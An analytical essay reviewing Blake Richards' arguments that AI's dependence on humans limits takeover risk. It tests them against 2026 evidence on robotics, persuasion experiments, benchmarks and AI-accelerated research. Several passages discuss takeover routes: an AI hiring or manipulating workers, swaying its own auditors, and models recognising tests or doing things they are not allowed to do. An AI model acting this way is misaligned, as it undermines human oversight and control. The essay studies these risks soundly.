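A superintelligence would presumably recognise that it depends on people and try to preserve humanity, which is "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours." Richards and colleagues say this dependence would end if machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making, cable-laying, construction and logistics. A superintelligence might then decide that people were superfluous and kill them. They expect full automation to be a long process, with each major step giving people a chance to see the danger growing and intervene.

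Talking to Krohn, Richards put more weight on ecology. He thought many of his colleagues feared AI because they had a pure computer science background and misunderstood natural selection, which mostly favors species that find a niche complementing the others. Species fight for dominance when they share a niche, which AI and people don't. He concluded that any AI "worth its salt" that wanted to survive would want people to survive too. He was not certain of this, but he was confident enough not to lose sleep over AI.

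The biology supports his argument less than he suggests. Natural selection produces mutual help by weeding out, over many generations, the organisms that did badly without it, and no company trains an AI that way. The Devonian plants killed other organisms as a side effect, without competing with them or hunting them, and many people who worry about AI expect it to kill people in the same way. The rest of his argument is a claim about prudence, that a clever agent doesn't destroy what keeps it running.

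Humans are a hard case for that claim. Richards accepts that people have driven other species to extinction and overtaxed their environment, and he calls this an example of human stupidity. But an AI that was as good at science and as careless about ecology as people are would be stupid in the same way, and could still be deadly. Bengio also assumes machines that want to survive, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported that Bengio fears human extinction within ten years from machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

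### Keeping people alive without leaving them in charge

An AI that needs miners needs their labour, but it doesn't need them to vote, own anything or decide what happens next. People depend on plants for oxygen and food, yet they have cleared forests and bred crops to suit themselves. The essay's three routes all lead to extinction, but a takeover could instead leave most people alive and permanently powerless, which is also an existential risk. Richards did tell Krohn that he thought it unlikely that a rogue AI would enslave humanity, because a truly intelligent AI would look for the best ways to work with people. Whether those ways leave people in control depends on the AI's other goals.

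A student of mathematics and philosophy made this objection in a reply on LessWrong. He accepted that AI was a long way from sustaining itself, but argued that if people were only necessary in the medium term, they would still have handed the future to an AI that kept them as a resource. He also thought that AI and people could compete for resources later, for instance if an AI wanted to cover the land with solar panels.

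In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate, the sceptic, Timothy B. Lee, grants a version of this. Lee is a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years, and Ajeya Cotra, who debated him, works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Cotra asked about an AI that directs unskilled workers through head-mounted cameras and earpieces. Lee thought that such an AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace the workers. He guessed that it would need tens of millions of workers, and he hoped they wouldn't put up with it. If Lee is right, AI could still need human hands many years after it stops needing human judgment, and that need would give people little protection during those years beyond their ability to refuse.

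Richards and his co-authors raise the possibility that a superintelligence could manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. In response, they propose working on the manipulation that already happens, mostly by human scammers using AI. They argue that society should invest in training and tools against manipulation by AI, like the training that teaches people to recognise phishing and the software that helps to block it. They say that guessing at a superintelligence's tactics yields no concrete defences or rules, though it may be intellectually interesting.

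This advice is sensible, but it doesn't answer the objection that manipulation removes the protection dependence is supposed to give. The essay covers only what to do about manipulation today. To the extent that training against phishing works, it works against swindlers of human ability, and the essay has already granted that the AI would be far more capable.

The AI may not have to deceive anyone, either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter in 2026 that a rogue AI with physical goals would have to use robots or get people to work for it. He was discussing Tactus, a textile glove that tracks the wearer's hand and measures the force at each fingertip, and he imagined a rogue AI paying people to wear such gloves. An AI with money could hire the people it depends on, and most of them would have no reason to think anything was wrong, since workers seldom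 know everything their employer is planning.

### The checkpoints in 2026

Evidence can do more to settle how long the dependence lasts than any other part of the argument. In *Self-sufficient AI*, published on 5 January, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone that matches the essay's condition almost exactly. The milestone is a population of AI systems that could survive and keep growing if every human died. It would have to run the mines, chip factories and power stations, and build the robots that repair them. She treats this as a requirement for an AI to kill everyone and survive, so on extinction she and Richards agree about the condition but disagree about when AI will meet it.

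She thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years at under 10 percent, gives a median estimate of fifty years, and sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Nobody is close to it yet. Cotra estimates that companies make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and she agrees that the robots aren't very useful. She mostly blames their brains, which could improve quickly. Lee also blames their bodies. Human hands have a great many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. A human body also lasts for decades and heals when cut, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is uneconomic. Six years earlier, Lee had visited a company that makes sidewalk delivery robots and written that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still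 aren't everywhere.

McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* says that robot perception and behaviour still lag behind AI for vision and language, and that progress remains largely confined to indoor or carefully arranged settings. Richards made a similar point to Krohn in 2023. He said engineers can't use backpropagation to design a good limb, so the work has to be slow and careful. Krohn replied that simulators help, and Richards agreed that they help a lot but not enough.

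Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about how many robots an AI civilisation would need. Cotra thinks millions of bodies could sustain one of reasonable size. Lee has in mind between 100 million and a billion, and expects reaching that number to take ten to twenty years from the first robot with all the physical abilities of a person, which doesn't exist yet. If factories make 10,000 humanoids this year, output doubles every year and no robot ever wears out, the total passes five million in the ninth year, 100 million in the fourteenth and a billion in the seventeenth. Wear would delay each of these dates.

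Supply chains may be harder to automate than any single factory. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge, such as which settings a particular machine needs, is in those workers' heads. A mine in Chile also needs someone there for the 1 percent of the work that robots can't do. Cotra replies that automating chip-making jobs would pay very well because chip production can't keep up with demand. She thinks AI systems will either train on those jobs or become good enough learners to work them out by trial and error.

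All of these estimates assume roughly today's pace of progress, which a superintelligence might exceed. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, Cotra expects AI to beat the best humans at any remote computer task by the early 2030s. It could then use human labour to build itself robot bodies, and stop needing that labour within one or two years. Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that he expected an even faster transition. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he thinks superintelligent systems would create a robot economy in months, partly by converting car factories, which already use similar components. That timeline seems very optimistic for mines and chip plants. But the essay grants that there is a superintelligence and still assumes, without defending the combination, that robotics will keep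 advancing at the speed of human engineers.

A checkpoint also helps only if people stop at it. Automating a warehouse or a chip factory looks like ordinary business, and each step makes money for whoever takes it. Cotra thinks there will probably be an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research and development, many robots are at work, and nobody is sure how replaceable the few remaining people are. Richards expects AI to remain mostly a tool, and he thinks a fully automated economy would be a dystopia because people flourish when they have many different things to do. That is a reason to stop, but a company competing with others is unlikely to act on it.

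Weapons are the checkpoint that worried Richards most. The essay says that if governments are building autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, everyone should be "ringing alarm bells". He told the Super Data Science Podcast that in an ideal world military AI would only assist human decisions, but that he didn't expect this to hold. Krohn pointed to the war in Ukraine, where drones that can choose their own targets are more effective because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator. Richards agreed that armed forces everywhere would feel this pressure, and said it kept him up at night. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial from the same year, said that an arms race in AI-powered military technology was already under way. This falls short of handing an AI the nuclear arsenal, but within months of naming a point at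 which people should intervene, Richards was predicting that they would go past at least the earlier stages of it.

### Whether the risk deserves priority

Much of the essay is about which AI risks deserve attention. Richards had already written on Twitter in 2022 that he found it "kinda funny" to worry about a future superintelligence when "dumb AI with super power over people's lives" was a more immediate threat. He thought superintelligence was unlikely enough this century, and irresponsible use of dumb AI likely enough, to worry much more about the latter. He also suspected that half the appeal of worrying about superintelligence was that it let people in technology avoid hard questions about the present.

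According to the essay, making extinction a global priority would draw effort away from surveillance, disinformation, biased models and the effects of AI on workers, because governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can't study everything. It could also lead to the wrong rules. For example, a ban on releasing models openly makes sense as a defence against an AI that escapes onto the internet, but it may reduce transparency and protect monopolies.

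Richards and his co-authors compare the case for prioritizing AI risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so by this reasoning avoiding hell outweighs every other concern, however unlikely hell is. They doubt that AI researchers accept the same reasoning about AI, since most researchers keep working on AI and don't want governments to control it like nuclear weapons research.

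Byrnes had answered the tweets in *Response to Blake Richards* a year before the essay appeared. He argues that the answer to whether misuse of AI is a serious problem doesn't settle whether loss of control over AI is one, just as deaths from heart disease today are no reason to dismiss worries about rising sea levels. He expects that if one problem is serious, the other probably is too, because they share some causes. For example, nobody can easily inspect what a large trained network is doing, which makes both problems worse.

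Byrnes is right that harm from today's AI is no evidence against a future takeover. But this doesn't answer the point about limited resources, and he concedes in a footnote that money given to one cause isn't available for another. He wants people to choose by estimating how much good each option would do. If loss of control has a 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people within twenty years, the expected loss is 800 million deaths, which outweighs a certain but moderate harm to democracy and equality. He imagines Richards replying that the chance is really one in a gazillion, and says that their actual disagreement would then be about the probability.

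The comparison with Pascal fails for the same reason. Nothing in that calculation is infinite, and 10 percent is not a tiny probability. The comparison is fair against someone who says that extinction deserves priority however unlikely it is, but not against someone who thinks it fairly likely. Researchers' jobs are poor evidence of what they believe about the odds, because they may think that others will build the technology anyway, or that they can make it safer from the inside. The essay also claims that attention to existential risk may impair work on known harms but not the reverse. If attention is limited, though, attention to known harms also leaves less for existential risk.

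Richards' position was milder than the articles' titles suggest. The essay supports some research on extinction risk and objects only to ranking it with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In September 2023, he told an interviewer from the AI safety community that he would have backed a statement calling extinction from AI something researchers need to consider. He compared the evidence with climate science in the 1970s, before the data were clear, and said he would make AI safety a priority if the evidence came to resemble that of climate science around 2000.

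He doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it has. The November 2023 interview is his last known full statement on the subject. None of the 2025 and 2026 papers on his Google Research page is about existential risk. Mcdevitt (2026), in *Blake Richards wins Schmidt Sciences Polymaths Award*, reported on 22 September that Richards will receive up to $2.5 million over five years to build AI models of individual minds from brain scans, genetic data, and people's life stories, art and poetry. In his remarks there, he talks about replacing broad psychiatric diagnoses with a more exact picture of each person and doesn't mention takeover.

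## How the 2022 claims compare with AI systems in December 2026

Most of Richards' 2022 claims were about what AI systems would be able to do, so they can be checked against the systems built since then. His remarks about scaling have held up well, but his forecast that AI would stay specialized has not, though part of his reasoning may still be right.

### One model and many fields

Richards listed jobs that he thought no single system would ever combine. A general language model now handles one of them, conversation, by itself. With proteins, it can do roughly what Byrnes said a competent human would do, which is run AlphaFold or a similar program and explain the result, though the specialized network still predicts the shape. Traffic lights and factories still run on their own control systems, and a general model can at most help write the software for them. Richards is still right about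 his list if one network has to do every job itself. If the network may use tools, as Byrnes would allow, it can also handle proteins, and whether it can handle traffic and factories depends largely on whether anyone connects it to the equipment.

His claim about coding is easier to test. If coding skill came without other skills, a model's rank on coding tests would be a poor predictor of its rank in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields, such as coding and mathematics.

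Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to describe each model's ability with a single number. (Shah, who had answered Richards in 2022, is a co-author.) In their formula, a model has a capability C, a benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the model's expected score depends on the gap between C and D:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

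A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 1, GPT-4 would therefore score 50 percent and GPT-5 about 74 percent. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation. The same method produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, a running score for new models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes a similar pattern across 156 language models and ten benchmarks, where one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance.

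Some of this agreement is due to the passage of time. Newer models are usually built with more computation and beat older ones on almost any test, so a comparison that runs from 2019 to 2025 will show high correlations, as Epoch AI points out. Similarly, in a school with pupils from five to eighteen, taller pupils tend to know more words because they are older.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for what remains. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and models get better at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

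There is some evidence for the contingent world. After removing the general component, which captured about half the variance, Epoch AI found a weaker pattern that separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They were unusually good at multi-step computer tasks and unusually poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit apparently didn't spread to everything else. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software benchmark, while several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

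Richards said that making an AI better at coding wouldn't make it better at other things. In a contingent world he would be largely right, but broad models would exist anyway because companies train them on everything they can. This weakens his conclusion, since a model that can plan and persuade is no safer for having been trained on each skill separately. The need for separate training would still affect how fast a self-improving system could gain new skills without human help. Such a system would have to find training data and tests for every new skill, whereas in a deep world it would gain new skills without them.

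### Coders that can also persuade

The benchmarks in these studies mostly cover mathematics, code, science and puzzles. Richards' main example of a skill a coding AI would lack was manipulating people, and there is now direct evidence on a closely related skill.

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

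The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in views against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
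| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

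The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from making more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. Making many claims takes less subtlety than the word "manipulation" suggests, and a program that writes quickly and was trained on a great deal of text can do it almost by default.

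In the fourth experiment, which used real money, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised 21 pence more per person and the canvassers 7 pence more.

Anthropic's models have been strong at both coding and persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.6 for the donation experiment because Claude had been the most consistently persuasive model in the earlier experiments, and Epoch AI's analysis found that Anthropic's earlier models leaned more towards coding than any other developer's. Richards' picture of the gifted programmer who can't handle people is therefore a poor description of the AI systems that companies sell, though this evidence doesn't show that learning to code made Claude persuasive.

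However, the effects had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

Hidden persuasion also seems much weaker than open argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, and it moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. An AI that has to hide its purpose is more like the first chatbot.

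*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds almost no sign that AI persuasion succeeds outside experiments. One campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7 percent of them replied. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations in the report reached a real audience. He argues that people in a study have agreed to listen, while people elsewhere mostly ignore strangers. Linch (2026) reaches the same view more cautiously in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, and thinks researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or computer security.

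Voters can ignore a persuasive AI more easily than its supervisors can, because an engineer checking an AI's work has to read what it writes, often at length. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a system with the wrong goals could sway the people auditing it. None of these experiments tested this, and an auditor who expects to be misled may be harder to persuade than a volunteer discussing British policy.

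Richards also doubted that a coding AI would know how to avoid people's control. Developers now report that their models sometimes do things they are not allowed to do, and that newer models more often recognise when someone is testing them. Shah thought an escaping AI would need to know that people were watching it and that they would object to its goals. Recognising a test is a step towards knowing that people are watching.

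### Faster research, and whether it runs away

AI now does enough AI research to speed it up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside investigation so far. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, staffing figures, computing power records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively credited AI assistance with 80 percent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

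The doubling is a rough estimate. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measurement is also getting harder as models improve.

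Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. This is awkward for Richards because the index covers many fields. He expected an AI that was good at code to help produce better coders, but AI assistance is helping to produce models that are better across a wide range of tests. He could reply that people still decide what to train the new models on, so the breadth could come from their choices.

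The effect of doubling the speed of progress depends heavily on whether the gains compound. If the pace doubles once and stays there, the company makes a steady two years of progress every year. Suppose instead that each year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles the speed again. If the first year's worth takes six months, the second takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and the whole infinite series takes twelve months. No real process could follow that series to its end.

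Cotra (2026) makes the same distinction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks METR's findings mean that it already has. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A single doubling doesn't show whether the acceleration will compound, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

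Richards could still be right that AI improvement won't become a runaway process. But his reason, that improvement would stay inside one field, now looks weaker than an ordinary concern about bottlenecks.

Deciding which research is worth doing may be a bottleneck. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set AI agents at Anthropic to work on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. But an agent working on a measurable fault can try something, check the score and try again, while nobody has a score for how promising a proposal is before the work begins.

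Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested that kind of judgement in *TASTE*, using 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model picked the proposal that experts preferred 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, a difference of several points can easily be luck, so these results don't show that models are getting worse. Still, this is some of the best recent evidence for Richards' idea that a system can have one skill and lack another, because the agents could do research well when they had a clear target, but models remained poor at choosing one.

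### The test Richards set

Richards said he might accept that scale is all you need if larger models stopped making silly mistakes without any change in architecture or in how researchers feed in the data. Nobody has run that experiment at the frontier. Since 2022, developers have made models larger, but they have also changed the data and added extensive reinforcement learning after the first stage of training on text, so nobody can say how much of the improvement scale alone would have produced.

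The way it happened fits his other predictions fairly well. He said people would always have to choose training data carefully, and Epoch AI describes developers investing heavily in specialized data, such as practice environments for particular industries. He also bet on transformers "plus other stuff". Transformers are still the usual design, and much of the other stuff has been new ways of training them.

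AI systems also still make silly mistakes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, models that were out-arguing world champions couldn't reliably keep to a word count. The researchers asked for a certain number of words so that the AI's messages would be as short as a debater's, but some models regularly wrote too much and others too little. The researchers had to recalculate each model's target every day to bring its average into line. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through and the goal was 54, its target for the second half would be 48.

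By the letter of his test, then, Richards has no reason to change his mind about scale.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Richards has since helped to make progress on long-term credit assignment. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, December 2025) came from his team at Google. His co-authors include Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, who also wrote the 2023 essay with him.

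The paper deals with a weakness in how language models learn from reward. A model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and standard reinforcement learning explores by varying those tokens. It may therefore never find a reward that comes only after a long run of correct choices.

Kobayashi and colleagues used two simple worlds, a grid and a physics simulation of a four-legged robot. In both, an agent had to visit coloured places in a certain order while avoiding walls. The researchers first trained networks to predict the next action of agents that were already competent, without giving the networks the agents' destinations. In the grid world, the network still learned to represent a longer plan from predicting single steps, and the researchers could read the agent's current destination from the network's internal activity.

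They then added a second network that steers this activity. It learned to hold one setting while the agent travelled to a destination and to switch to another on arrival, so reinforcement learning could choose between settings instead of between single movements. In a hypothetical grid task with 100 moves, each in one of four directions, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves. If the task is instead treated as a sequence of five destinations, each in one of eight colours, there are only 32,768 possibilities. The method solved tasks with rare rewards on which ordinary reinforcement learning failed, including longer routes in orders the networks had never seen.

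This makes credit assignment easier by reducing the number of decisions between an action and its result. Richards described a much harder case, in which the result comes a month later, after thousands of unrelated events. The researchers tested the method in small simulated worlds, not on a commercial chatbot.

Commercial models have become much better at long tasks. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues estimated that the trend in capability up to late 2025 corresponded to the time horizon doubling about every five months. But an AI may need less than a month for a task that takes a person a month, and a programming task gives feedback throughout, whenever a test fails or the code doesn't run. A model can therefore get good at such work without connecting an action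 to a result that arrives weeks later.

The networks in the December 2025 paper learned to represent destinations without receiving any reward. This also supports, at least on a small scale, Shah's suggestion that a model could learn to plan by learning to predict.
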